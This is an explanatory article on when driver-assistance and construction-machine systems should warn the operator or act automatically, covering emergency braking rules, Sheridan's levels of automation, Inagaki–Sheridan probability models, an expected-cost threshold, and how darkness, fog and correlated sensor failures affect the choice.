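# When driver-assistance systems should act on their own and when they should warn the operator

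## What it means for a system to warn or to act

Driver-assistance systems use sensors, software and controls to help a person operate a vehicle or a working machine. When a system detects danger, warning-type support alerts the operator, who decides whether and how to respond. Action-type support brakes, steers or stops the machine without waiting for the operator. Most new cars have both. Engineers have argued for decades over how much a machine should do on its own. The question matters most at night, in fog or dust, and around blind areas, where the operator may never see the hazard.

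### A pedestrian in the dark

In this example, a car is travelling at 60 km/h on an unlit road with its headlamps on low beam. A pedestrian standing 4 m to the right of the car's path starts to walk across it at 5 km/h. These figures come from a night test in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the online text of the US braking rule for cars and light trucks. The example also assumes that the sensors detect the pedestrian in time and that the brakes can slow the car at 9 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

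Three seconds before the collision, the car is 50 m away and the pedestrian is just setting off. The driver may not see anything yet. At 1.8 seconds, when the car is 30 m away, an alarm sounds and a red symbol lights up near the driver's line of sight. Up to this point, it makes no difference whether the car can brake by itself.

If the system can only warn, the outcome depends on how soon the driver brakes. A driver who brakes one second after the alarm has 13 m left and hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds has 5 m left and hits the pedestrian at about 49 km/h. A driver who looks up, sees only darkness and waits to be sure hits the pedestrian at 60 km/h.

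If the car has automatic braking, it brakes one second before the collision would happen, 17 m from the pedestrian, whether or not the driver has moved. It stops in a little over 15 m, just short of the pedestrian.

An alarm 2.5 seconds before impact would give the slower driver, who takes a second and a half to react, time to brake at the same moment as the automatic system. But at that point the pedestrian has taken only a step or so, is still 3.5 m from the car's path, and may well stop. Because a warning has to give the driver time to react, it has to rest on an earlier and less certain prediction, while automatic braking can wait until the danger is clearer. UN Regulation 152, an international rule for cars and vans reproduced by the automotive information service MarkLines, reflects this difference in its definitions, under which the system warns when it detects a "potential" collision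 and brakes for an "imminent" one.

Early prediction leads to more false activations, meaning warnings or automatic actions when there is no real danger. The UN rule for trucks and buses, in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, states that false warnings or braking should not become so common that drivers switch the system off. The US rule includes tests for false braking, in which a car at 80 km/h must drive over a steel road plate, and between two parked cars, without adding 0.25 g or more to any braking by the driver.

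### The two basic products

Forward collision warning (FCW) alerts the driver that the vehicle is about to hit something ahead. The US rule requires a steady red symbol and a sound of at least 800 Hz that pulses 6 to 12 times a second and is 15 to 30 decibels louder than the cabin. The car must also turn down any music it is playing. These requirements are meant to make the driver react, because FCW alone does not apply the brakes.

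Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is braking that the vehicle applies itself when a collision is imminent and the driver has not braked enough. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, adopted its AEB rule in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, which describes AEB as having three components. The first warns the driver, the second brakes if the driver does not respond to the warning, and the third adds braking force if the driver responds but brakes too gently. A car with AEB in this sense therefore also has forward collision warning (FCW), so comparisons of "warning" with "braking" usually compare warning alone with warning plus braking.

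The rules differ on the order and timing of warning and braking. The US standard requires a warning and then braking for a car ahead, but for a pedestrian it requires both without fixing the order. A proposed amendment to the UN regulation would require the warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking, or at the start of braking if there is too little time (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152*, 2026). That exception matters when someone steps out from between parked cars, because the sensors may first detect the person when the brakes should already be on, too late for a warning alone to help.

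The US rule emphasizes darkness because 77 percent of the country's pedestrian deaths occur in the dark, by NHTSA's count. The night tests run at 0.2 lux or less, effectively without street lighting, and the car must avoid touching the test mannequin without any braking by the driver. The tests do not cover rain, fog or smoke. Manufacturers are finding them hard to pass. Automatic braking is now standard on almost all new light vehicles in the US, but preliminary tests of 2025 models showed trouble at high speed and in low light. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 (*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*).

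### Perception, decision, action

Driving is a continuous process of perception, decision and action. *Driver Behavior Monitoring. Part I. Application to Adaptive Automation Implementation* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006) bases its account of assistance on this sequence. It points out that each stage depends on the one before, so a driver who misperceives the road cannot make a decision that suits it. In the crashes that a 1979 US study by Treat and colleagues investigated in depth, recognition errors were a definite cause in 41.4 percent and decision errors in 28.6 percent. Recognition errors included inattention, distraction and failing to look properly before a lane change, while decision errors included misjudging distances and making false assumptions about what another driver would do.

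Assistance can enter the chain at several points. Inagaki (2008), in *Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding*, describes a system with three layers, built in a Japanese government project:

- The lowest layer improves what the driver perceives. A night-vision display that picks out pedestrians does this kind of work.
- The next compares the driver's behaviour with the traffic and gives an alert when the two do not match.
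- The top layer acts, either because the mismatch persists after the alert or because too little time remains for the driver to deal with it.

These layers address different failures. Inagaki distinguishes the driver who has misread the situation from the driver who has read it correctly but has no time left to respond. An alert can correct a misreading if it comes early enough, but it does very little for a driver who already knows about the danger and is still moving a foot towards the pedal.

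Most products combine the layers in stages, with the milder ones first. The pre-crash systems that Inagaki describes tighten the seat belts and urge the driver to brake, and some then brake automatically if the driver is late. Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project, which began in 1991, lists automatic avoidance as the last of six forms of help and reserves it for drivers who have not responded to a warning or have not done enough. Lane-change systems also combine warning and action. NHTSA (2025) pairs blind spot warning with blind spot intervention in its consumer testing programme, though it has postponed those tests by a model year. For reversing, a table in *System Limitation Experiences by Swedish Drivers Using ACC and LKA*, by Klingegård and Larsson, runs from a camera picture that informs, through object detection that warns, to rear automatic braking that acts.

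### Emergency functions and partial automation

Automatic emergency braking rarely acts, and then only for a second or two, so the driver does all the ordinary driving. Partial automation steers and controls speed continuously, and the driver must supervise it at all times. SAE International, the engineering society whose scale of driving automation the car industry uses, calls it Level 2. It typically combines adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, with a function that keeps the car in its lane. Both emergency braking and partial automation are action-type support and may use the same camera and brakes, but partial automation changes the driver's job from driving to supervising.

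Emergency and continuous functions also differ in who turns them on. Under the US standard, emergency braking must return to its default setting each time the driver starts the car, and manufacturers may not offer an ordinary off switch. Police vehicles are one of the few exceptions. Continuous functions run when the driver chooses. Klingegård and Larsson, who call these "comfort" systems, surveyed Swedish drivers in 2021 and found that 84 percent of adaptive cruise control users switched it on always or often, compared with 57 percent for lane keeping. Nearly half of the lane-keeping users had been unable to use the function because of weather, and 45 percent because of glare. Klingegård and Larsson recruited through Facebook and most respondents were men, so the exact shares may not hold for all drivers. Still, the survey suggests that continuous assistance is often unavailable in the conditions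 where the driver also sees worst.

Continuous and emergency functions can interact in traffic. Inagaki gives the example of a driver who follows another car on adaptive cruise control, assumes the system will handle any braking, and rests both feet well away from the pedals. If the car in front stops hard, that driver will brake late. The continuous function has then helped create an emergency that an emergency function may have to resolve. Studies of driver attention therefore need to be sorted by the kind of system the drivers had. A finding that people look away from the road under partial automation does not by itself show that having emergency braking causes them to do so.

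### Levels of automation

Warning and acting are two regions on a longer scale of automation. The American engineer Thomas Sheridan developed the usual version, which has ten levels. Inagaki (2018), in *自動化レベル* ("Levels of automation"), traces the idea to the 1970s, when engineers used it to think about problems such as controlling the Apollo lunar lander. Inagaki, Itoh and the psychologist Neville Moray later added a level 6.5 to fill a gap they found between levels 6 and 7.

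| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of possible actions |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 6.5 | Acts while telling the human what it is doing |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
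| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and does everything, ignoring the human |

The important boundary is between levels 5 and 6, because level 6 is the lowest level at which the system can act without the human's consent. Inagaki and Itoh note that from level 6 upwards, the human may no longer be in command.

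The main example is a driver who is about to pull out to the left and has not noticed a faster car coming up from behind. An alert about that car is at level 4. A system could instead resist the turn by making the steering wheel heavy, which the driver can overcome (soft protection), or by locking it, which the driver cannot overcome (hard protection). Either kind of resistance is at level 6.5 if it arrives together with a warning and at level 7 if there is no warning. Emergency braking that starts at the same time as its alarm is also at level 6.5.

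The neighbouring levels are poorly suited to emergencies. At 60 km/h, a half-second veto period lets the car travel another 8 m before it acts, which is too far in the case of the pedestrian in the dark. Level 7 acts immediately, but the driver feels the car do something before learning why. Human-factors researchers call this an automation surprise, and Inagaki and Itoh devised level 6.5 partly to prevent it.

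The scale is a limited measure of how much a system interferes. Soft and hard protection share a level, although only soft protection leaves the driver a choice. Inagaki and Itoh also place at level 8 a system that detects the driver glancing repeatedly at the mirror and silently readies the emergency brakes in case the car ahead slows. The driver feels nothing, so this system interferes far less than a locked wheel, which is at level 6.5. The scale records who decides and when the human finds out, but how hard and how long the machine acts, and whether the driver can override it, need to be described separately.

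### Excavators, loaders and dozers

Construction and mining machines pose the same choice. The boom, bucket or blade, engine housing and cab posts hide much of the ground around an excavator, loader or dozer, and people on foot often work within a few metres. A driver on a dark road might still see the pedestrian in the headlamps, but even in daylight an operator needs a mirror, a camera or a colleague's signal to detect a worker behind the engine housing.

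These machines travel slowly, so covering 17 m in a second is mostly not a concern. But an excavator can strike someone without travelling, because its upper body rotates and swings the heavy counterweight through the space behind the operator. "Action" here can mean stopping the swing or the boom as well as braking. On Sheridan's scale, a buzzer that warns of a person behind the machine is at level 4, like the lane-change alert, and a system that stops the swing as the buzzer sounds is at 6.5. Deciding who is in danger may be the harder part, because workers often have to stand near an excavator to do their jobs, whereas pedestrians are rarely in a traffic lane.

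## The argument for letting a system act without the driver

A car that brakes for a pedestrian before its driver has reacted takes control without the driver's request. Engineers call this machine-initiated trading of authority. In an emergency the car has control for only a second or two, but this breaks the rule that the human must have the final say, which has long guided the design of aircraft automation.

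### The rule that the human must be in command

Human-centred automation is a design approach in which machines assist people who stay in charge. Its most detailed version comes from aviation. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA report, started from the pilot's responsibility for the safety of the flight. US regulations give the pilot in command almost unlimited authority to meet that responsibility. Billings reasoned that pilots must be involved in the flight to command it, and that they must be informed to be involved. They must also be able to monitor the automation, which is possible only if it behaves predictably.

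Billings's other reason was that digital equipment fails at unpredictable times and with unpredictable effects. Someone has to notice the failure, correct its effects and keep the aircraft flying until the equipment recovers. People can do this because they can pick out signals from noise, reason under uncertainty and cope with events that no designer foresaw, but only if they are following what is going on. Billings cites a China Airlines 747 near San Francisco whose crew, after an engine failure, missed several clearly visible signs that the autopilot was working at its limits. FAA's *Automation*, a set of design requirements from the US aviation regulator, includes the same two reasons, responsibility and machine failure, and also calls for manual override.

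*Cognitive Technologies*, a 1985 article by Woods, gives a further reason. It discusses computers that recommend a solution and leave a person to accept or reject it. The person is responsible for the outcome and can in principle overrule the machine. In practice, Woods warned, some users will reject whatever the machine proposes, while others will stop judging for themselves because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. Woods called this a responsibility/authority double-bind. People who refer a problem to a human specialist generally avoid it because they hand over both responsibility and authority.

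With an emergency brake, the machine similarly makes the decision while the driver remains responsible. But a collision alarm is close to the situation Woods described. The driver has about a second to accept or reject the machine's judgement, and on a dark road there may be nothing visible to check it against. Woods's argument therefore supports warnings less than it first appears to.

### Why the rule depends on the operator and the time

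Inagaki (2006), in *Design of human–machine interactions in light of domain-dependence of human-centered automation*, replied that people have limits and that the rule suits aircraft better than cars. Airline pilots train continually, whereas most drivers get no further training after getting a licence. Pilots also have more time to respond. A collision-avoidance system tells them to climb or descend 15 to 35 seconds before the other aircraft is closest, and they should respond within 5 seconds. A terrain warning gives them 20 to 30 seconds. A car's collision warning gives the driver a few seconds at most.

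Inagaki's evidence on drivers comes from 359 head-on and rear-end collisions in Japan between 1993 and 2001, for which investigators had detailed data on speed and position. In 37.9 percent of cases the driver neither braked nor steered. Another 42.6 percent only braked, 5.6 percent only steered and 13.9 percent did both. The sample excludes drivers who reacted and avoided a collision, and it doesn't show how many of the passive drivers would have responded to an alarm. Still, in more than a third of these crashes, a system that acts only after the driver brakes or steers would not have acted at all.

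Even trained operators with time to respond can fail to act on a warning. In September 2005 a container ship struck and capsized a fishing boat off Hokkaido. According to a newspaper report that Inagaki cites, the ship's collision alarm went off, but the navigator and the lookout failed to take the necessary measures.

Billings had left room for such cases. The NASA report accepts automation for tasks so time-critical that people may be unable to perform them effectively. Inagaki also points out that Billings wrote that automation should never assume command "except in pre-defined situations". The disagreement is therefore about which situations to pre-define.

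Inagaki's analysis of aborted take-offs shows how one might decide when a system should act without the operator. If an engine fails during the take-off run, the pilot should stop if the plane is below a certain speed, called V1, and continue if it is above V1, because the remaining runway is too short for stopping. Inagaki built a probability model that included the reliability of the engine alarm, the pilot's hesitation and the expected loss from a wrong decision. Under this model, the pilot should decide when the plane is far below V1, but the computer should decide very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate over whether the alarm is genuine. Between those speeds, who should decide depends on the circumstances.

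The take-off model also led to a better warning. An "engine failure" alarm means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to work out which applies. Inagaki concluded that if pilots are to keep command at all times, they need a display that shows directly whether to go or abort. In a flight simulator, the clearer message reduced overruns, and there were none when the computer could also take over. A clearer alarm may be a simpler fix for some failures that seem to call for automatic action.

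### Omitted actions and wrong actions

Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, distinguishes two kinds of driver error by sorting actions into those the situation requires, those it allows and those it rules out. An omission error is a failure to take a required action, such as braking when the car ahead slows sharply. A commission error is taking an action that the situation rules out, such as moving into a lane where a faster car is approaching from behind. If an action is merely allowed, the system has no reason to interfere, whether or not the driver takes it.

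| | Omission: the driver does not brake | Commission: the driver steers into an occupied lane |
|---|---|---|
| Warning-type support | Urges the driver to brake | Urges the driver to stop the manoeuvre |
| Action-type support | Applies the brakes | Resists or blocks the steering |

A warning leaves the decision with the driver, so it is compatible with human-centred automation. It fails if the driver has too little time, is distracted, or dismisses the alarm because of a reasonable but mistaken interpretation. If the system acts on its own, it avoids these failures, but what this means for the driver depends on the action. Automatic braking does something the driver has failed to do, while blocked steering overrules something the driver has decided to do.

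Inagaki distinguishes two kinds of machine authority and sees no serious concern about letting a machine act when the human cannot. Letting it stop people from doing what they want is more controversial. Drivers in simulator experiments made much the same distinction, accepting automatic braking more readily than a blocked lane change. Commission errors call for more care because a driver who is turning the wheel may have seen a fallen load that the sensors missed, while a driver who has done nothing usually has no plan for the system to disrupt.

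The choice between soft protection (a heavy steering wheel) and hard protection (a locked one) matters most for commission errors. Inagaki describes soft protection as meant to correct the driver's understanding of the traffic, while hard protection is meant to prevent the collision itself. A driver who wrongly believes that the lane is free can push through soft protection and crash. Hard protection stops that driver, but it also stops a driver who is right, and either may be startled by a wheel that will not turn. Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project favored soft protection in its guidelines, which say that the driver should be able to override a system while it is acting.

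### The Inagaki–Sheridan model

*Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) expresses the argument in probabilities. In its braking example, the traffic situation is either unsafe (U), because the car ahead is slowing sharply, or safe (S). The driver is taking either the necessary action (A) or no action (NA). The computer can misjudge both the situation and the driver's action, so the model puts the computer's judgements in quotation marks. For example, P("U"|U) is the probability that the computer judges the situation unsafe when it is unsafe.

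The computer checks the traffic first. If it judges the situation unsafe, it checks whether the driver is braking. It gives support only if it concludes both "U" and "NA", and that support is either a warning or automatic braking. The model rests on four assumptions, of which the last two are implicit in the equations:

- Errors about the traffic and errors about the driver are statistically independent.
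- The alarm and the brakes work whenever the computer calls for them.
- Automatic braking prevents the crash whenever the computer triggers it.
- A driver who responds to the warning also prevents the crash.

Now suppose that the situation is unsafe and the driver is doing nothing. If IA means that the driver initiates an action after the warning, the chances of preventing the crash are:

- **Warning:** P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)
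- **Action:** P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

The two expressions differ only in the last factor, the chance that the driver responds. A probability cannot be greater than 1, so the warning can never do better than the action. If the computer recognises 95 percent of unsafe situations and 98 percent of passive drivers, automatic braking prevents about 93 percent of the crashes. If 60 percent of drivers respond to the alarm, a warning prevents about 56 percent. (These percentages are illustrative.)

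In this model, machine-initiated trading of authority prevents more crashes whenever the driver might not respond. The computer's errors do not change this ranking, because a hazard it misses triggers neither the brakes nor the alarm. But the result follows almost directly from the third assumption, that automatic braking always works. Real brakes may start too late or act on a slippery road, and an attentive driver with an early warning might steer around the obstacle. If automatic braking can fail, its advantage depends on whether it succeeds more often than the driver does.

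In the model, when the situation is safe and the driver is rightly not braking, the probability of wrong support is P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA), whether the system warns or brakes. A false alarm annoys the driver and may make them distrust the system, while false braking can get the car hit from behind. The system may also brake when the driver is already braking, but this should be rare because the car can easily detect pressure on the pedal.

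Inagaki and Sheridan note that a system could reduce false activations by waiting for more information, and that waiting makes a warning less useful to a greater degree than it does automatic action. However, their equations leave out time and give warning and braking the same rate of false activations. A real car can wait longer for better evidence before braking than before warning, so in this respect the model understates the case for automatic action.

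For lane changes, the checks run in the opposite order. The computer first infers that the driver intends to change lanes, for instance from frequent glances at the side mirror, and then looks for a faster car behind. If BO means that the driver breaks off the manoeuvre, the chances of preventing a crash are:

- **Warning:** P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|warning)
- **Soft protection:** P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|soft protection)
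- **Hard protection:** P("A"|A) × P("U"|U)

Hard protection does at least as well as the other options, for the same reason as before. In the model, whether soft protection does better than a warning depends on whether drivers yield more often to a heavy steering wheel or to an alarm.

Inferring an intention is also harder than detecting a foot on the brake, since a driver may look in the mirror without planning to change lanes. A mistaken alarm will irritate that driver, but silent steering resistance will go unnoticed because the driver does not turn the wheel. Announcing the resistance with a sound removes this advantage, but without the sound, a driver who does turn the wheel is taken by surprise.

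### A rule that includes the costs

Inagaki and Sheridan discuss the consequences of false activations but do not quantify them. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, had used expected value to decide whether a human or a machine should detect failures. Their criterion uses the probabilities of misses and false alarms, the benefits and harms of each decision, and the prior probability of a failure. A similar calculation gives a simple rule for choosing between warning and action.

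Suppose that a system has detected a possible hazard, and let:

- p be the probability that the hazard is real
- e_a be the probability that an automatic action averts the crash
- e_w be the probability that a warning averts it
- C be the cost of the crash
- W be the cost of a false warning
- F be the extra cost of a false action over a false warning

If the system acts, the expected cost is p(1 − e_a)C + (1 − p)(W + F). If it only warns, the expected cost is p(1 − e_w)C + (1 − p)W. The cost of a false warning appears in both and cancels out. Acting is cheaper when

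p(e_a − e_w)C > (1 − p)F

The left side is the expected benefit of the additional crashes that action prevents, and the right side is the expected cost of acting for nothing. Solving for p gives the threshold above which the system should act:

p > F / (F + (e_a − e_w)C)

Suppose, for illustration, that e_a = 0.9, e_w = 0.3, C = 1000 and F = 20. The threshold is then 20/620, or about 0.03. Leaving out W, the expected loss at p = 0.10 is 28 for acting and 70 for warning. At p = 0.01, it is about 21 for acting and 7 for warning. With these values, the system should brake at p = 0.10, even though it is far more likely to be wrong than right, because a crash does so much more harm than a false stop.

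The answer is sensitive to F. On a busy motorway, the car behind may be too close to stop, so braking for nothing becomes more dangerous:

| Extra cost of a false action (F) | Probability of a real hazard above which to act |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8% |
| 20 | 3.2% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 200 | 25% |
| 600 | 50% |

A crash at motorway speed may also do more harm, which would lower the threshold. If C and F both double, the threshold does not change. With F back at 20, the threshold rises to about 17 percent if the driver averts 80 percent of crashes after a warning, because automatic action then prevents few additional crashes.

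The rule's main weakness is that it treats each decision as a single event. At a threshold of 3 percent, a system could brake falsely about 30 times for each real hazard and the rule would still favour braking. Few drivers would put up with that, and if they switched the system off, e_a would fall to zero. False warnings also do delayed harm, because drivers who stop believing the alarm respond to it less often, which lowers e_w. Any realistic value of F has to include the effect of a false action on the driver's later behaviour.

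### Estimating whether the danger is real

The rule also needs a good estimate of p, which is easy to confuse with the quality of the detector. According to *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of alarms will concern a real one, even if the system detects most hazards and has a low false alarm rate.

The same detector can justify automatic braking on one road and only a warning on another. Suppose a detector recognises 99 percent of real hazards and wrongly reports a hazard in one of every 1,000 safe situations. If one situation in 10,000 is dangerous, its reports are correct about 9 percent of the time. That is enough for automatic braking under the first set of costs, with F at 20, but not on the busy motorway, with F at 100. If only one situation in 100,000 is dangerous, about 1 percent of its reports are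 correct, and the system should only warn under either set of costs.

A system that overestimates p will act too often without any sign that something is wrong. If the software calculates a 20 percent chance of danger when the true figure is 2 percent, it will brake when it should have warned. Billings's worry about machines that fail unpredictably applies here. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after faulty sensor readings led an automatic system to push the nose down repeatedly, and the crews could not overcome its effects. A machine with authority to act needs a way to detect faulty sensor readings, and the operator needs a way to stop it.

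Hard protection requires the most certainty. In the lane-change example, suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that soft protection (the heavy wheel) prevents 70 percent of crashes and has an F of 10. Hard protection prevents 90 percent but has an F of 100, because it can stop a driver from swerving when they need to. If a warning still prevents 30 percent and C is 1000, soft protection becomes better than a warning at p = 2.4 percent, and hard protection becomes better than soft protection only at about 31 percent. Between those two values, soft protection is the best choice, even though hard protection always prevents more crashes.

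### From better perception to warning to action

A system can move from warning to acting as a danger develops. Inagaki's three-layer design first improves what the driver perceives, then warns, and finally acts. The cost rule suggests why this order makes sense. If a false warning costs 1 and the other values are those of the first example, warning is better than silence once p exceeds about 0.3 percent, and better than braking until p reaches 3.2 percent. Below that range, a clearer picture of the road may still help the driver with little downside.

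A real hazard moves through these stages over time. For the pedestrian on the dark road, p is low at the first step and e_w is still high, so a warning does the most good. A second and a half later, p is high and e_w is close to zero, so the case for braking is strong. Waiting longer would raise p further, but e_a would also start to fall.

The choice also depends on the driver's state, which Inagaki's project in Japan tried to measure in several ways. Pressure sensors in the seat could distinguish a driver who was ready to brake from one with both feet on the floor. Another method counted a truck driver's mirror glances over the previous 10 seconds and detected the intention to change lanes a couple of seconds before the manoeuvre. Such measurements improve the estimate of e_w in the cost rule, so the system could act earlier for a driver who is unlikely to respond. But some of the signals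 are ambiguous. For example, the temperature at the tip of the nose can fall because a driver is thinking hard or is tense. The methods also need tuning to each person.

How long the system should wait between warning and acting is a separate question. Inagaki reports 3,000 computer simulations in which a driver using adaptive cruise control follows a car that brakes hard. One design only sounded an alarm, another braked if the driver did not respond to the alarm within a set time, and a third braked as the alarm sounded. The alarm-only design led to significantly more collisions than either alternative, and the design that braked at once led to none. The simulated drivers became less vigilant during a long, peaceful trip, so the size of the effect depends on how well the model describes real drivers.

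### Who bears the cost of a false action

The expected-cost rule adds up harm regardless of who suffers it. When a car brakes although there is no hazard, it may injure its own occupants or the people in the car behind, who did not buy the system and cannot switch it off. If a manufacturer or an owner chose the threshold by counting only the harm to the car's own occupants, F would be too low and the car would brake too readily.

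The same reasoning applies to crashes. A pedestrian's injuries belong in C, although the pedestrian has no say in the design either, because leaving them out would make the car brake too rarely. Someone has to count the harm to everyone on the road, so the presence of other people is a reason for public rules on both missed hazards and false braking, but it does not by itself favour warnings.

Even when every harm is counted, some people may object to the trade. Preventing one death by causing several minor rear-end collisions reduces the total harm, but the people in the cars behind are injured for someone else's safety. The objection is strongest when the system acts on weak evidence. It weakens somewhat as more cars get automatic brakes, because a following car that can stop by itself makes false braking less dangerous and lowers F for the car in front.

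## What poor visibility changes

A warning can prevent a crash only if the driver finds the hazard, believes the alert and responds in time. Poor visibility makes each of these harder, so it lowers e_w, the chance that a warning averts the crash. Automatic braking doesn't depend on the driver doing any of them, which is the case for giving a system more authority at night or in fog than on a clear day. This argument holds only while the sensors can still detect the hazard.

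How easily a driver sees a hazard depends on its apparent size and its contrast with the background. According to NHTSA's *Examination of Reduced Visibility Crashes and Potential IVHS Countermeasures* (1995), drivers must be closer to see an object with lower contrast, and without enough contrast even a large object stays hidden. Glare makes this worse. Jones, Ungewiss and colleagues tested 15 people aged 55 to 81 with healthy eyes in a night-driving simulator, using moving LED lamps to imitate oncoming headlights (*Contrast Sensitivity and Night Driving in Older People*, 2022). The glare reduced the drivers' contrast sensitivity, and drivers with low contrast sensitivity detected hazards later. Scores on a standard high-contrast eye test did not reliably predict who would detect them late. The study was small and included no young drivers, but it suggests that someone can pass such a test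 and still miss a pedestrian in dark clothes.

A warning is harder to believe on a dark road because a false alarm and a real one can look the same, so a driver who has had several false alarms has some reason to wait before reacting.

A driver who sees a pedestrian can brake without trusting the alarm. When visibility is poor, trust can partly replace sight, because a driver who trusts the alarm can brake without seeing anything. An alarm in the dark is therefore more useful as an order to brake than as a prompt to look around. But an automatic brake can do the same job about a second sooner than a driver following that order.

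### A pedestrian at 25 metres

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, and the driver and the sensors can both first detect a pedestrian in its path at 25 m. The alarm sounds immediately. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to start braking, while an automatic system takes 0.3 seconds. Braking slows the car at 8 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a slippery one.

| | Dry road | Slippery road |
|---|---|---|
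| Warned driver | Needs 33 m; hits at 40 km/h | Needs 45 m; hits at 45 km/h |
| Automatic braking | Needs 16 m; stops 9 m short | Needs 28 m; hits at 18 km/h |

The driver covers almost 21 m before touching the brake, which leaves 4 m to slow down. On the slippery road, neither a warning nor automatic braking prevents the collision, but the automatically braked car hits with about a sixth as much energy.

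The two braking rates and the 0.3-second delay are assumptions. The reaction time has better support, though no single value fits every driver. *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles*, a 2026 paper on warning cyclists, cites earlier work by Olson and Sivak for a minimum of about 1.5 seconds in drivers who are already alert. *What factors influence drivers' response time for evasive maneuvers in real traffic?* (Dozza, 2013) measured response times from recordings of everyday driving. The median was 1.38 seconds by day and 1.63 seconds at night, according to *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (2025), and the night times ranged from 1.07 to 2.88 seconds. These times cover evasive manoeuvres in general, so drivers with a clear alarm might react faster. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (2016) discusses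 evidence that drivers in very urgent situations can brake within a second.

On the dry road, a driver has to brake within 0.93 seconds to stop in time. One who brakes after one second hits the pedestrian at 14 km/h, and one who takes Dozza's night-time median to brake hits at 45 km/h. A driver who takes longer than 1.8 seconds hits the pedestrian before braking. The automatic system has the same 0.93-second limit, so it could spend another 0.6 seconds confirming that the pedestrian is real and still stop.

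The example also assumes that the driver and the sensors detect the pedestrian at the same distance. If a sensor detects the pedestrian at 60 m, a warned driver has plenty of room to stop, provided the driver brakes before seeing the pedestrian. A driver who waits until the pedestrian appears at 25 m, and then takes one more second to start braking, again hits the pedestrian at 14 km/h. If fog cuts the sensor's range to 10 m, even the automatic system hits the pedestrian at 36 km/h.

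### How many crashes involve poor visibility

How much poor visibility matters depends on whether one counts all the crashes that happened in it or only those it caused. The first number is large for pedestrians. Of the 7,080 pedestrians killed on US roads in 2024, 76 percent died in the dark and 20 percent in daylight, according to NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026). Of all those killed, 73 percent were away from an intersection, where a driver may be less ready for someone to cross.

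The National Academies' *Improving Pedestrian Safety at Night* (2025) notes that darkness also accounts for most of the increase in pedestrian deaths since 2010. Fatal pedestrian crashes at night rose 84 percent, from 3,030 in 2010 to 5,578 in 2023, while those in daylight rose 28 percent, according to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication.

The figures for crashes of all kinds are much older. NHTSA's 1995 report found that about 43 percent of police-reported US crashes in 1991 happened in bad weather or outside full daylight. Fog accounts for a small part of these crashes. *Why do drivers maintain short headways in fog?* (Saffarian, Happee and de Winter, 2012) cites a 1994 estimate that puts fog's share of fatal crashes at one to three percent.

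The number is far smaller when researchers count the causes of crashes. The 1979 study by Treat and colleagues blamed many crashes on recognition errors, but identified reduced visibility as a probable or certain cause of at most 0.5 percent. The difference may be partly due to how investigators classify crashes. When a driver fails to notice a dim object, an investigator can blame the driver's attention or the light, and a better view might have helped in either case. Police records give a figure in between for pedestrians. *Comparing a Timed Exposure Methodology to the Nighttime Recognition Responses* reports that 733 (15 percent) of the 4,735 pedestrian deaths in the US in 2014 carried the code "not visible".

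The 76 percent overstates what better detection could achieve, because night-time crashes also involve tired and drunk people. The driver, the pedestrian or both had been drinking in 43 percent of fatal pedestrian crashes in 2024. But NHTSA's 1995 report describes an analysis of fatal crashes from the 1980s in which poor visibility at night was a major factor for pedestrians and cyclists and had little to do with other crashes. Drivers therefore need help in the dark mostly to protect people outside cars.

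The same report examined 53 crashes that poor visibility had probably or possibly caused. In 62 percent of them, after weighting for severity, the driver made no attempt to avoid the collision. Some of these drivers had not realised they were about to crash, so an alarm might have helped them. Others had realised too late to do anything. The data do not show how large each group was.

### When eyes and sensors fail together

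Fog, glare and darkness can impair sensors as well as drivers. An automatic brake is most valuable when it detects hazards the driver misses, so its reliability in those situations matters more than its average reliability.

Let d be the probability that the driver misses a hazard and s the probability that the system misses it. If the two failures are independent, the probability that both miss it is d × s. If they have a correlation of ρ, the probability is

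ds + ρ√(d(1 − d)s(1 − s))

Suppose that the driver and the system each miss 20 of every 100 hazards:

| Correlation between failures (ρ) | Hazards that both miss, per 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 14 |
| 1 | 20 |

If the system's failures are independent of the driver's, it catches 16 of the 20 hazards the driver misses. With a correlation of 0.6 it catches only about 6, and with perfect correlation it catches none, although it still detects 80 percent of all hazards.

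It is hard to make even two machines fail independently. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained neural networks to classify simple images and varied their design, training data and starting values. The errors of even the most different networks had a correlation close to 0.6. Giving the networks different views of the same object, as a stand-in for different sensors, lowered the correlation but did not remove it. These were small academic tests, and the correlation between a driver's errors and a braking system's could be higher or lower. But the tests show that developing systems separately is not enough to make their failures independent.

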